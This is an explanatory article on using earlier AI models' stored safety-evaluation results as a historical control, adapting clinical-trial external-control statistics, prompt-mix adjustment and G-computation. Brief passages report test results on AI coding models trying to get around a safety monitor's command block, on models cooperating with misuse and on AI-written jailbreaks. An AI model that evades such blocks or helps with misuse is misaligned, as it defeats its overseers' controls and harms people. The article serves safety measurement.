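# Using earlier models' evaluation results as a control group for a new AI model's safety rate

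## Earlier models as a control group

Before a developer releases an AI model, testers give it a set of prompts, many of which invite a harmful answer, and graders (people or other AI systems) mark each answer as safe or unsafe. The model's safety rate is the share of answers marked safe. Developers usually want to compare this rate with an earlier model's to see whether safety has improved, but the earlier model often answered different prompts because testers have since rewritten the set. Suppose the new model is safe on 96.0% of 2,000 current prompts, and the earlier model was safe on 97.2% of 5,000 other prompts a year ago. The new model may be less safe, or the difference may come from the change in prompts.

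The new model appears less safe under a standard significance test. The difference is −1.2 percentage points with a standard error of about 0.5, which is too large to attribute comfortably to chance in the selection of prompts. But the test assumes that both sets of prompts come from the same pool, and the new prompts may simply be harder. If the earlier model would have scored only 95.0% on them, the new model is safer by one percentage point. Settling the question requires the earlier model's safety rate on the current prompts, which nobody has measured.

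Medical statisticians have worked on a similar problem for about fifty years. They call a comparison group from outside the study an external control, and they have developed ways to adjust for differences between that group and the patients in the study. Their literature is about patients, so applying its methods to the safety rates of AI models is an inference rather than an established practice.

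### External controls in medicine

In an ordinary clinical trial, researchers randomly assign patients to a new treatment or a control treatment, so that the two groups otherwise differ only by chance. Sometimes this isn't possible, for example because a disease has too few patients or because doctors think it wrong to give a placebo to someone who is dying. Researchers can then compare the treated patients with people outside the trial, using data from earlier trials, disease registries or health records. *Externally Controlled Trials* (Zhu, Izem and colleagues, 2026) reviews these designs. An outside group from an earlier period is called a historical control, and an earlier model's stored results would be one.

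In 1976 the statistician Stuart Pocock set out six conditions for an acceptable historical control group, which Harton, Segal and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Real-World and Randomized Control Trial Data Using Data-Adaptive Weighting*, quote in full. In paraphrase:

1. The historical patients received a precisely defined treatment, the same one that the new trial's control patients receive.
2. They took part in a recent study with the same rules of eligibility.
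3. Researchers evaluated the treatment in the same way.
4. The important characteristics of the patients have a similar distribution in both groups.
5. The same organisation ran the earlier study, with largely the same investigators.
6. Nothing else gives reason to expect different results.

An AI developer meets some of these conditions well. A stored model is exactly the same treatment each time if the testers also keep its settings fixed, and the same company ran both tests. The third and fourth conditions are harder to meet because graders and the mix of prompts change. In medicine, too, historical data only occasionally meet the conditions exactly, according to Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues (2020) in *Summarising salient information on historical controls*. They would pool old and new controls without adjustment only where both come from essentially the same study.

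A historical comparison can still be biased when it meets most of the conditions. *Clinical Trials* (Pocock, 1983) describes 19 cases in which an American cancer research group used the same treatment in two consecutive trials. Without bias, the death rates in each pair should have been close. Instead, the change between trials ranged from −46% to +24%, and in four pairs the difference was significant at the 2% level. Chance alone would be expected to produce fewer than one such pair in 19. *A comparison of randomized concurrent control groups with matched historical control groups* (Diehl and Perry, 1986) looked at 43 historical groups that matched a randomised control group in disease, stage and follow-up. In 42% of them, the outcome differed from that of the randomised controls by more than 10 percentage points. Some of those differences must be due to chance, but chance doesn't explain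 a gap like the one *Assessing Clinical Trials* (Gore, 1981) reports for anticoagulant drugs after a heart attack. Non-randomised studies suggested that the drugs prevented 53% of deaths, while randomised trials later found that they prevented 20%.

An example in Pocock's book suggests that statistical adjustment can sometimes correct this. In a large prostate cancer trial, oestrogen gave no survival benefit over placebo. When analysts compared placebo patients from the first half of the trial with oestrogen patients from the second half, oestrogen appeared to help, because the early patients were older and in poorer condition. The false benefit disappeared once they adjusted for age and condition. Pocock was still sceptical of the general method, because old records are often poor, researchers may not know which characteristics matter, and adjusting for patients' characteristics doesn't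 correct for changes in how the trial was run. Nearly the same arguments apply to prompts. Adjustment can work if the testers recorded the features that made the new prompts harder, but there is no guarantee that they did.

Regulators have come to accept external controls within limits. *Considerations for the Design and Conduct of Externally Controlled Trials* (2023) is a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. It remains a draft, and the FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, a list covering January to 20 October 2026, includes no final version. The FDA asks companies to choose the control group and the method of analysis before the trial begins, and to document every data source they considered, so that nobody can pick the control that makes the drug look best. An AI developer with several old test sets may be tempted to pick the one that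 makes its new model look safest. The guidance covers records of individual patients, not summary figures. For AI, that would mean keeping the graded answer to each prompt as well as the final percentage.

The FDA also expects external controls to be convincing mainly when the effect is large, and it advises against using them to show that a treatment is "non-inferior", meaning not meaningfully worse than the control. Both points apply to the 1.2-point question, because "the new model is no less safe" is a non-inferiority claim and the effects are small. *The Use of External Controls in FDA Regulatory Decision Making* (Jahanshahi, Gregg and colleagues, 2021) reports 45 approvals that used external controls between 2000 and 2019 in selected fields outside cancer, 36 of them for rare diseases. After one of the approved treatments, a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy, 90% of infants were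 alive without a ventilator, against 25% in the historical group, a difference too large for a bias of a few points to overturn.

Only five of the 45 approvals used controls from earlier clinical studies, the source most like a stored evaluation. In one of these, a company compared 223 epilepsy patients on lamotrigine with the control arms of eight earlier trials of other drugs. FDA staff considered each of Pocock's conditions, and the agency's advisers voted 14 to 0 to accept the comparison. European regulators are working on their own paper. According to the summary in EMA (2025), participants at a European Medicines Agency workshop in November 2025 agreed that external controls can support a decision but cannot replace randomised evidence.

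### From patients to prompts

The design translates term by term.

| Clinical trial | Model evaluation | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Prompt | one row of data |
| New treatment | New model | A = 1 |
| Control treatment | Earlier model | A = 0 |
| Patients in the trial | Current prompts | Z = 1 |
| Patients outside the trial | Historical prompts | Z = 0 |
| Age, disease stage and other characteristics at the start | Recorded features of the prompt, such as topic, language or type of attack | X |
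| Outcome | Graded answer | Y = 1 if safe, 0 if unsafe |

For any prompt, write Y(1) for the grade that the new model's answer would receive and Y(0) for the grade that the earlier model's answer would receive. The quantity to estimate, which statisticians call the estimand, is the difference between the two models' mean safety on the current prompts:

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | Z = 1] = θ₁ − θ₀

Here E stands for an average, the bar means "among", and θ₁ and θ₀ are the safety rates of the new and the earlier model on current prompts. Zhu and colleagues similarly define the target of an externally controlled trial as an average over the trial's own patients. The choice of population matters because a new model might be much safer than the old one on medical questions but no safer on cyberattacks, and then the size of the improvement depends on how many prompts of each kind the average includes.

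The new model's results estimate θ₁ directly. The difficulty is θ₀. Someone who subtracts the stored rate from the new one is using h = E[Y(0) | Z = 0], the earlier model's rate on historical prompts, in place of θ₀. Adding and subtracting θ₀ shows what this does:

θ₁ − h = (θ₁ − θ₀) + (θ₀ − h) = τ + (θ₀ − h)

The second term, the bias, is the difference between the earlier model's safety rates on the two prompt sets, whether it comes from features the testers recorded or from anything else. It does not depend on the new model. With the 95.0% supposed above, τ is +1.0 points and the bias is −2.2 points, which add up to the −1.2 points the developer sees.

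### Two designs

In the simpler design, only the new model answers the current prompts, and the earlier model's stored results are the entire control group. Medical researchers call this a single-arm trial with external controls. Every row of the data then has Z = A, meaning that the new model gave every answer to a current prompt and the earlier model gave every answer to a historical prompt. Because the model and prompt set change together, an analyst cannot separate their effects using the data alone. The analyst has to assume that, among prompts with the same recorded features, the earlier model would be equally safe on average in both sets, and cannot test that assumption with these data.

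The alternative is a hybrid design, in which the testers also run the earlier model on some of the current prompts. These new answers are the re-run control, and they supply the missing combination, Z = 1 with A = 0. Jahanshahi and colleagues point out that Pocock wrote his conditions for combining historical patients with a randomised control group, not for replacing that group. The FDA's draft guidance does not cover hybrid trials. Zhu and colleagues give two reasons why the hybrid is generally less prone to bias. The trial's own controls give a valid estimate on their own, though it may be imprecise, and they let analysts check the external controls for bias. Both reasons apply to prompts, provided the testers randomly choose which current prompts the earlier model will answer.

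### When borrowing is worth considering

Testers can give the same prompt to both models and observe both Y(1) and Y(0). In a clinical trial, a patient normally receives one treatment, and nobody learns what the other would have done. Doctors can sometimes give both treatments in turn to a patient with a lasting condition, but the first may change the patient before the second begins. Because answering a prompt doesn't change it, testers can use identical prompts for both models, which removes the difference between prompt sets and usually makes the comparison more precise. The ethical reason for using external controls, to avoid denying patients a treatment, doesn't apply to models either. A developer who can easily re-run the earlier model on every current prompt therefore has little reason to borrow old results.

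Reusing an earlier model's results is useful when re-running the full evaluation on that model is impossible or expensive. The developer may have retired the model, or an outside tester may have lost access to it. Running a model on a list of prompts is cheap, but grading the answers may be expensive. If a specialist needs half an hour to judge an answer about virology, 2,000 extra answers take a thousand hours. In red-teaming, people try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model and adapt each message to its last reply. Replaying an old conversation to a different model is therefore not the same test, and a true re-run means hiring the people again. Tasks in which a model works for hours as an agent, using software tools, are expensive to repeat because of the computing bill.

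When failures are rare, a small re-run may be affordable but still give the tester almost no information. If a model fails once in 10,000 prompts, a re-run on 1,000 prompts will find no failures about 90% of the time. An archive of 200,000 of the model's answers would contain about 20 failures.

### Bias against variance

Borrowing replaces a small sample of the right thing with a large sample of something similar. Zhang, Han and Zhang (2026), in *A Model-Robust G-Computation Method for Analyzing Hybrid Control Studies Without Assuming Exchangeability*, describe the hybrid design in these terms, as a possible gain in efficiency that carries a risk of bias. Mean squared error, the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth, puts both on one scale. Split the error of an estimate of θ₀ into the part that persists on average (the bias) and the part that varies from sample to sample.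 When the error is squared and averaged, the cross term vanishes, which leaves

mean squared error = bias² + variance

In the same example, suppose the developer can re-run the earlier model on 200 randomly chosen current prompts. For a safety rate near 97%, the resulting estimate is unbiased and has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so its mean squared error is about 1.36 squared points. The 5,000 stored results have a standard error of only 0.23 points, or a variance of about 0.05. Their mean squared error is smaller than that of the re-runs as long as their bias is below the square root of 1.36 − 0.05, or about 1.1 points. With 1,000 re-runs, the tolerable bias falls to about half a point.

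That threshold may be too lenient. A bias of 1.1 points would pass the test against 200 re-runs, but it would also account for nearly all of the 1.2-point gap that started the inquiry. A developer who cares about which model is safer, and not only about being close on average, should want the bias well below the threshold. The usual margin of error doesn't reveal this bias because it reflects only variance. With 5,000 stored results, the margin is ±0.5 points, but the estimate it surrounds may be wrong. Adding more stored results of the same kind narrows the margin without reducing the bias.

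Most of the trial methods fall between two extremes, simple subtraction and a pure re-run. They use recorded features to reduce the bias, which often increases variance. Zhang, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Outcome Regression Methods for Analyzing Hybrid Control Studies*, compare three such methods, all of which start from a model that predicts the control outcome from those features. They find that each method balances bias and variance differently.

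## How changes in the prompt set distort a comparison

An earlier model's recorded safety rate can mislead when testers change the prompts, which they often do. Companies describe their tests in system cards or model cards, which usually compare a new model with an earlier one. Sometimes the company gives both models the same prompts, but at other times it introduces harder prompts or changes the prompt categories.

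### How developers compare successive models

A prompt set becomes less useful as models improve. By 2025, OpenAI's recent models were almost perfect on its standard set of requests for forbidden content. Testers call such a set saturated because it can no longer show whether a new model is safer. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it planned to stop publishing those results and rely on "Production Benchmarks", a harder set that represents conversations with real users. These conversations usually run over several turns, and OpenAI told readers to expect lower scores. Anyone who compared GPT-5's score on the new set with an older model's score on the standard set might see a fall in safety that came entirely from the change in prompts.

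OpenAI avoided this mistake by also reporting scores for its older models o3 and GPT-4o on the new set. It used the latest versions of those models and noted that the scores might differ from those published at launch, which implies that it ran the older models again. Anyone who reuses published results faces a separate problem if the company has updated the model since launch, because the results may describe a version that nobody uses any more.

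OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) more strictly compares GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant (there was no 5.4), using an exact paired McNemar test. This test counts only the prompts where one model's answer was safe and the other's was not. If the two models are equally safe, each of these disagreements is equally likely to favour either model, and the test calculates how unusual the actual split would be. Both models must have been graded on the same prompts, and an external control doesn't provide such pairs.

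OpenAI also changed its categories. It merged "hate" and "harassment", which overlapped, and renamed "violence" as "gore" without changing the test. An analyst who matches old and new results by name would mistake gore for a new category. The merger is harder to correct for. Suppose an earlier model was safe on 95% of hate prompts and 85% of harassment prompts. Its rate on the merged category depends on how many prompts came from each and how many appeared in both. An analyst can calculate it from the graded answer to every prompt, but not from the two percentages alone.

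xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has kept one of its prompt sets. For the refusal results in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company reused the test it had introduced with Grok 4, which consists of several thousand harmful requests in six languages. It had already reused the test for xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025). As long as the set stays the same, the mix of prompts cannot explain a difference between two of these models. But the refusal table for Grok 4.20 has no column for Grok 4, so a reader has to take the earlier result from the earlier card. There is also little left to compare, because Grok 4.20's rate of harmful answers rounds to 0.00.

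xAI does show Grok 4 next to Grok 4.20 in an automated audit, where one AI system constructs scenarios that tempt another to misbehave. The audit tool builds on software from 2026, after xAI published Grok 4's card, so xAI must have run Grok 4 again.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again gives scores for the latest versions of earlier models, which implies that OpenAI re-ran the tests. OpenAI also warns that scores found only in older cards are generally not directly comparable, because its policies, graders and datasets change. In effect, it advises against using its own stored results as an unadjusted control group.

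In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, a second model can block a command it judges unsafe, and one of OpenAI's tests measures how often the coding model then tries to get around the block. In early September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, did so in 5% of runs. Later that month, it reported 7.3% for the same model on a slightly updated version of the test. The 2.3-point change must come from the update or from chance. A developer who tested a new model on the updated version and compared it with the stored 5% would have wrongly attributed that change to the new model.

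Some prompt sets are designed to be hard for earlier models. OpenAI had AI attackers write jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, to defeat past GPT models. On the high-risk biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the time and GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3% of the time. OpenAI says low scores from earlier models are expected on such prompts. Its Production Benchmarks also concentrate on cases that existing models handled badly. A clinical trial would be distorted in a similar way if it enrolled mainly patients for whom the old drug had already failed.

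It is harder to tell how other companies obtained their comparisons. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 5 performs comparably to Opus 4.8 in harmlessness evaluations, and that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 match or exceed Mythos 5 in cybersecurity. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its tests of longer conversations to reflect new kinds of attack, and it describes the model's overall performance as comparable to that of Sonnet 4.6. The comparison is fair if Anthropic also ran the updated tests on Sonnet 4.6, but if the Sonnet 4.6 results come from before the update, they are an external control.

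Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card gives only the change from Gemini 3.6 Flash. On an automated test of text safety, the newer model was 1.17 points worse, almost exactly the gap in the opening example. Google describes this as similar performance. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes static tests of chemical and biological risk, whose fixed questions Google could also put to an older model. Readers can't tell from a change in points or the word "comparable" whether a company re-ran the earlier model.

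### How much real prompts change

A test set can also change without anyone trying to make it harder, because testers often draw prompts from users' conversations and users change. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) measured this change in English prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million queries that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They grouped the prompts by date, type of user (how early people began and how often they wrote) and place. Their method, LENS, pairs one group of prompts for training a model with a different group for testing it, and they built 192 such pairs.

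The researchers measured the difference between two groups of prompts with a score called MAUVE, which represents each text as a list of numbers and compares how the two groups are distributed. A score near 1 means the groups are similar, and a score near 0 means they barely overlap. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 on average. Prompts from different periods scored 0.54, those from different types of user 0.61, and those from different places 0.05. In a sample that the researchers read, later prompts tended to be longer, with more detailed instructions about format.

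Seegmiller and Preum then trained 81 models, using three small open models and 27 sets of training prompts. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of a version trained on prompts from the test group and judged which were better, using 57,600 evaluation prompts in total. When the groups came from different periods, the models trained on the earlier prompts lost 44% of the comparisons and won 37%. When the groups differed in type of user or in place, the mismatched models lost 88% in each case and won at most 2%. The three loss rates average 73%, which they describe as an average loss. This is the share of comparisons lost, not a 73% drop in performance.

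The similarity scores are more relevant than the competition between models to a developer who wants to reuse an old safety rate. They are good evidence that prompts collected some months apart are not samples from the same pool. In the competition, GPT-4o judged the general quality of the answers, not their safety. The study also varied what the models had learned, whereas a developer who reuses old results keeps the earlier model fixed and varies the test.

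The size of a shift was also a poor predictor of its effect. By MAUVE, prompts from different types of user were slightly more alike than prompts from different periods, yet models mismatched by user type lost twice as often as models mismatched by period. One likely reason is that the competitor in the time comparison had also trained on prompts from the earlier months, while the user groups had no prompts in common. In safety testing, too, a large change in the prompts may distort a comparison only slightly if the earlier model is about equally safe on the old and new kinds of prompt.

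### Splitting the raw difference

The bias from borrowing, θ₀ − h, has two parts, and recorded features can correct only one of them.

Suppose the testers have sorted every prompt into a kind, x, such as "ordinary" or "adversarial". Let p₁(x) be the share of current prompts that are of kind x, and p₀(x) the share of historical prompts. Let m₁(x) be the earlier model's safety rate on current prompts of that kind, and m₀(x) its rate on historical ones. The earlier model's overall rate on each set, θ₀ or h, is the average of its rates for each kind, weighted by their shares:

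θ₀ = Σ p₁(x) m₁(x)

h = Σ p₀(x) m₀(x)

Now consider Σ p₁(x) m₀(x), the rate that the earlier model would have on the current mix if it were exactly as safe on each kind of prompt as it was in the past. Adding and subtracting this quantity gives

θ₀ − h = Σ [p₁(x) − p₀(x)] m₀(x) + Σ p₁(x) [m₁(x) − m₀(x)]

Call the first sum M and the second R. The raw difference between the new model's rate and the stored rate is then

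θ₁ − h = τ + M + R

where τ is the true difference between the two models on the current prompts.

M is the effect of prompt-mix shift, a difference in recorded features between the two prompt sets. Statisticians call this covariate shift. If the current set has a larger share of prompts on which the earlier model is less safe, M is negative and the new model looks less safe than it is. A shift towards easier prompts makes M positive and the new model look safer than it is. M is zero if the mix stays the same or if the earlier model is equally safe on every kind of prompt.

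R is the effect of differences that remain between current and historical prompts with the same recorded features. It is negative if, on average, the earlier model would be less safe on the current prompts than on the historical ones. For instance, attackers may have found better techniques while testers still label every attack "adversarial". A negative R also makes the new model look worse than it is, while a positive R makes it look better.

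An analyst can calculate M without a re-run, using only the two mixes and the earlier model's historical rates. Calculating R also requires m₁(x), which is not available without a re-run. Subtracting M from the raw difference leaves τ + R, which equals the true difference τ only if R is zero. Analysts usually justify treating R as zero by assuming conditional mean exchangeability, which means that m₁(x) = m₀(x) for every kind of prompt in the current set.

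That assumption can fail badly for OpenAI's jailbreaks, which were designed to defeat earlier models. An old biology jailbreak and a new one may have identical labels even though the earlier model would handle the old one much better. R would then be negative, and an adjusted comparison would still understate the new model's improvement on these prompts. A different problem arises when the archive lacks the feature in question. If all the old prompts were single messages and the new ones are long conversations, the archive has no m₀(x) for long conversations, so the analyst has to guess it from other prompts or leave those conversations out of the comparison.

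### A worked example

Suppose the archive in the opening example holds 8,000 prompts, and the testers recorded whether each one was ordinary or adversarial.

| Kind of prompt | Historical prompts | Earlier model safe | Current prompts | New model safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6,400 (80%) | 6,336 (99%) | 1,000 (50%) | 990 (99%) |
| Adversarial | 1,600 (20%) | 1,440 (90%) | 1,000 (50%) | 930 (93%) |
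| All | 8,000 | 7,776 (97.2%) | 2,000 | 1,920 (96.0%) |

The new model is as safe as the earlier model on ordinary prompts and three points safer on adversarial ones, yet its overall safety rate is 1.2 points lower because half of its prompts were adversarial, compared with a fifth of the earlier model's. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference within groups reverses when the groups are combined.

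To remove the effect of the mix, apply the earlier model's rates to the current proportions:

0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 90% = 94.5%

The adjusted difference is 96.0 − 94.5 = +1.5 points. The effect of prompt-mix shift is M = 94.5 − 97.2 = −2.7 points. The same figure comes from multiplying the 30-point rise in the adversarial share by the earlier model's change in safety rate on such prompts, which is nine points lower (0.30 × −9). A weighted average is enough to predict the earlier model's rate when there are only two kinds of prompt, but with many recorded features the analyst needs a statistical model.

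The adjusted difference has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for it. It could still be wrong because of R. If the earlier model would really have scored 95.0% on the current prompts, as supposed earlier, then R is 95.0 − 94.5 = +0.5 points, the true difference is +1.0, and the terms add up as they should:

−1.2 = 1.0 − 2.7 + 0.5

Here the adjustment gets the direction right but overstates the improvement by half a point. The improvement would vanish if R were +1.5 points. If the residual difference affected only adversarial prompts, the earlier model would have to be safe on 93% of the current adversarial prompts instead of 90%. This might be the case if the old attacks came from skilled professionals and the new ones from an automated generator that produces many weak attempts.

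### Choosing the target prompts first

The +1.5-point advantage applies to a set that is half adversarial. If the rates for each kind of prompt stay the same, the new model would score 97.8% on the historical mix against 97.2%, an advantage of only 0.6 points. On adversarial prompts alone, the advantage is three points. The three figures are equally correct because each describes a different population of prompts.

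In this example the new model is never behind, whatever the mix. The ranking can reverse when each model is safer on some kinds of prompt, as happened with the two Instant models. OpenAI published these safety rates, with an asterisk for the statistically significant differences:

| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 92.5% | 93.4% | +0.9 |
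| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 92.7% | 95.7% | +3.0 |
| Extremism | 100.0% | 94.3% | −5.7 |
| Hate | 90.4% | 82.7% | −7.7 |
| Self-harm | 88.4% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| Gore | 86.7% | 70.3% | −16.4* |
| Sexual content | 85.7% | 80.6% | −5.1* |
| Sexual content involving minors | 84.5% | 81.0% | −3.5 |

If every category counts equally, GPT-5.3 Instant leads GPT-5.5 Instant by 90.1% to 85.7%. On the two categories of illicit behaviour alone, GPT-5.5 Instant leads by about two points. In a set of only nonviolent illicit requests and gore, GPT-5.5 Instant leads if more than about 85% of the prompts are illicit requests. Its leads in this table are small enough to be chance, so the table alone doesn't prove that the true ranking depends on the mix of prompts. But a year earlier, OpenAI reported in the GPT-5 card that GPT-5's fast version was significantly safer than GPT-4o on illicit requests and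 significantly less safe on threatening hate speech.

The Grok audit has the same pattern. According to xAI, Grok 4 cooperated with misuse in 19% of ordinary chat scenarios and Grok 4.20 in 14%. When the system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator gives a model) encouraged misuse, the rate was 16% for Grok 4 and 32% for Grok 4.20. Grok 4.20 would have the lower overall rate only if fewer than about a quarter of the scenarios included such a system prompt.

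A developer therefore has to decide which prompts matter before asking which model is safer. In the worked example, the target is the current prompt set. The new model has already answered all of those prompts, so only the earlier model's rate needs adjusting. This target is sensible if the set represents the risks that concern the developer now. If the developer wants to know what users will experience after release, the target should be the prompts that users are likely to send. The analyst would then need to know the mix of real traffic and adjust both models' rates to it.

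The two targets can give very different impressions of how much a model has improved. On the high-risk biology jailbreaks, GPT-6 Sol refused 85.8% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.8%, an improvement of 80 points. OpenAI also compared the two models on 50,319 coding tasks that represent its own staff's use. Monitors flagged serious misbehaviour in 0.083% of tasks for GPT-6 Sol and 0.131% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an improvement of about 0.05 points. The two tests grade different behaviour, but someone who saw only the jailbreak result would still have a poor idea of how much had changed in everyday coding. Giving both models the same tasks matters even more when failures are this rare, because a change in the task mix that raised the newer model's rate by 0.1 points would hide the entire improvement.

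A developer should write down the target set, the features that define each kind of prompt and the weight of each kind before anyone sees the new model's grades, so that it cannot pick whichever mix favours its new model. It should choose the control group in advance for the same reason.

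## Predicting the earlier model's rate with outcome regression

The worked example needed only two rates from the archive, 99% for ordinary prompts and 90% for adversarial ones. Real test sets have more features. Ten harm categories, five languages, four types of attack and three lengths of conversation make 600 kinds of prompt, and an archive of 8,000 prompts has about 13 of each. The earlier model failed 224 times in that archive, so most of the 600 kinds would contain no failures, and counting can't give a usable rate for each. An outcome regression predicts how likely the earlier model is to answer safely from a prompt's features. It has far fewer numbers to estimate because it assumes that the features combine in a simple way.

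### From old prompts to current ones

The method depends on conditional mean exchangeability, the assumption that makes R zero. In full it is

E[Y | X, A = 0, Z = 1] = E[Y | X, A = 0, Z = 0] = m₀(X)

The left side refers to current prompts and the middle to historical ones. Zhang and colleagues note that methods based on propensity scores usually need the whole distribution of outcomes to match, not just the mean. For answers graded safe or unsafe, the two requirements are the same, because the share of safe answers determines the distribution. They would differ if graders gave marks out of ten.

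The earlier model's rate on current prompts then follows in two steps:

θ₀ = E[Y(0) | Z = 1]

= E{ E[Y(0) | X, Z = 1] | Z = 1 }

= E[ m₀(X) | Z = 1 ]

The second line averages in two stages, first among current prompts with the same features and then across all the features. Any average can be split this way. The third line uses the assumption to replace the inner average, which nobody has measured, with m₀(X), which an analyst can estimate from the archive.

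The stored grade must also be the one that the earlier model's answer would receive under the present test, and the archive must contain prompts like each kind in the current set. Bertolini, Fuller and colleagues (2026), who work for a company that builds prediction models for trials, note in *Digital Twins as Synthetic Controls in Single-Arm Trials* that this overlap only has to hold in one direction. The archive can include many prompts unlike any current one without harming the comparison. But if it lacks a kind that the current set includes, a fitted regression will still return a prediction for that kind, but only by extrapolation.

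### G-computation step by step

Estimating m₀(X) and averaging it over the target population is called G-computation, which the epidemiologist James Robins introduced in 1986. For two AI models, it works as follows.

1. Choose features of the prompts that testers can record before any model answers, and record them in the same way for both sets.
2. Fit a regression to the earlier model's grades on the historical prompts.
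3. Use the fitted regression to predict, for every current prompt, the probability that the earlier model would answer safely.
4. Average these predictions to estimate θ₀.
5. Subtract the average from the new model's observed safety rate.

With n₁ current prompts, the last three steps amount to

τ̂ = (1/n₁) Σ [Yᵢ − m̂₀(Xᵢ)]

where Yᵢ is the new model's grade on prompt i and m̂₀(Xᵢ) is the prediction for the earlier model.

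The usual choice in the second step is logistic regression, which adds up the effects of the features on the scale of log-odds and so keeps every prediction between 0 and 1:

log[m₀ / (1 − m₀)] = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

In the worked example, the only feature, x₁, is 1 for an adversarial prompt and 0 for an ordinary one. The fitted coefficients are β₀ = 4.60 and β₁ = −2.40, which convert back to predictions of 99% for ordinary prompts and 90% for adversarial ones. Averaging these predictions over the current prompts gives the same +1.5 points as before, because the regression has as many coefficients as there are kinds of prompt. With the 600 kinds above, a regression with one term for each feature value would need only 19 coefficients, but it would assume that, for instance, switching to Hindi multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor for every type of attack.

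The FDA's *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023) describes nearly the same steps and presents them as one reliable method for yes-or-no outcomes. In a randomised trial, the analyst fits the regression to both groups and averages its predictions over everyone in the trial. The guidance explicitly excludes using covariates to control confounding in non-randomised trials, so it supports the calculation but not its use with an external control.

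A developer who wants a difference in safety rates should average predicted probabilities. Fitting one regression to both models' results and using the term for which model answered may seem simpler, but that term gives an odds ratio among prompts with the same features, and odds ratios do not average the way rates do. In the FDA's hypothetical trial, the drug's odds ratio is 8.0 in each of two subgroups and 4.8 in the two combined. A similar effect may appear in AI testing. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models unethical workplace requests along with software tools that could carry them out. Replacing a system prompt that called for ethical care with a neutral one raised the rate of harmful actions from 2.76% to 13.64%. Those rates imply an odds ratio of about 5.6, but the reported ratio is 11.47, a gap one would expect if the reported ratio compares otherwise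 similar cases.

### Choosing the features

A feature can bias the comparison only if it predicts the earlier model's failures and also differs in frequency between the two sets of prompts. Zhu and colleagues advise including strong predictors of the outcome and leaving out variables related only to which group a patient is in. A prompt's date may be related only to which set the prompt is in. Including it would also separate the two sets completely, leaving no historical prompts to compare with current ones.

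Harm category is an obvious candidate predictor. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash's rate of unsafe responses was 28.2 points below its average for physical harm and 17.2 points above it for psychological harm. But a broad category can hide differences between its prompts. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), 67% of OpenAI's safety prompts fall into one category, "illicit". OpenAI also labelled the prompts by intent, separating malicious requests from dual-use ones, which might have an innocent purpose. This label can distinguish prompts within the "illicit" category.

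Language can matter even more. Bonás and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, took harmful actions in 1.23% of English cases and 40.22% of Hindi ones, even with the ethical system prompt. But 12 of their 30 models had the same rate in both languages, usually zero. An analyst therefore has to estimate the effect of language from the earlier model's own results, not another model's.

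Labels leave out much of what makes a prompt hard. One alternative is a text embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt's content. *PredictaBoard* (2025) includes embedding-based predictors for 41 models, which forecast, before a model answers, whether it will succeed. Another alternative is to have a third model rate every prompt. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions on 18 scales, such as the amount of logical reasoning required. They used the ratings, together with a measure of how hard each question was to guess, to predict whether each of 15 models would answer correctly.

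G-computation averages its predictions, so the most relevant result is calibration, meaning how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. When the test questions resembled those used for fitting, the typical gap between the two was about one percentage point for the ratings and three for embeddings. When Zhou and colleagues held back whole benchmarks, which is closer to a developer's problem, the gap for the ratings grew to about four points, and the embeddings did much worse than the ratings. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in an average, but four points is still large compared with a difference of 1.5. The study also predicted whether answers were correct, and whether they are safe may not be equally predictable.

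Testers could also use the third model's graded answer as a feature, on the theory that a prompt that succeeds against one model is more likely to succeed against another. They would have to run the same version of the third model on both sets of prompts. The grade would be misleading if attackers had selected the new prompts because they succeeded against that model.

The regression should not include features of the compared models' own answers, such as their length or whether they are refusals. Suppose that on adversarial prompts the earlier model refuses half the time, and that all of its refusals and 80% of its other answers are safe, which gives the 90% in the example. The new model refuses 65% of the time and has the same safety rate within each group, so 93% of its answers are safe. If an analyst includes refusal as a feature, the regression predicts 93% for the earlier model too,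 and the three-point improvement disappears. The FDA repeats a warning from international guidelines against adjusting for anything that researchers measure after randomisation, because the treatment may have affected it. The number of turns in a conversation can be included if testers scripted the conversation in advance, but not if a red-teamer kept going until the model produced an unsafe answer.

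Testers who have kept the old prompts can label them today, with the same instructions and the same labeller as the new ones. Doctors lack this advantage because they can't go back and measure a patient's condition as it was ten years ago.

### Two sources of uncertainty

If the regression has the right form, the variance of the estimated rate splits into two parts, as Zhang and colleagues show. In the notation used here,

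Var(θ̂₀) ≈ Var[m₀(X) | Z = 1] / n₁ + d′Vd

The first part comes from the choice of current prompts. Another sample of 2,000 might contain a few more adversarial ones, which would change the average prediction. In the second part, V holds the variances and covariances of the fitted coefficients, and d measures how much the average prediction changes with each coefficient. More historical data shrink V but not the first part, which depends only on the current prompts.

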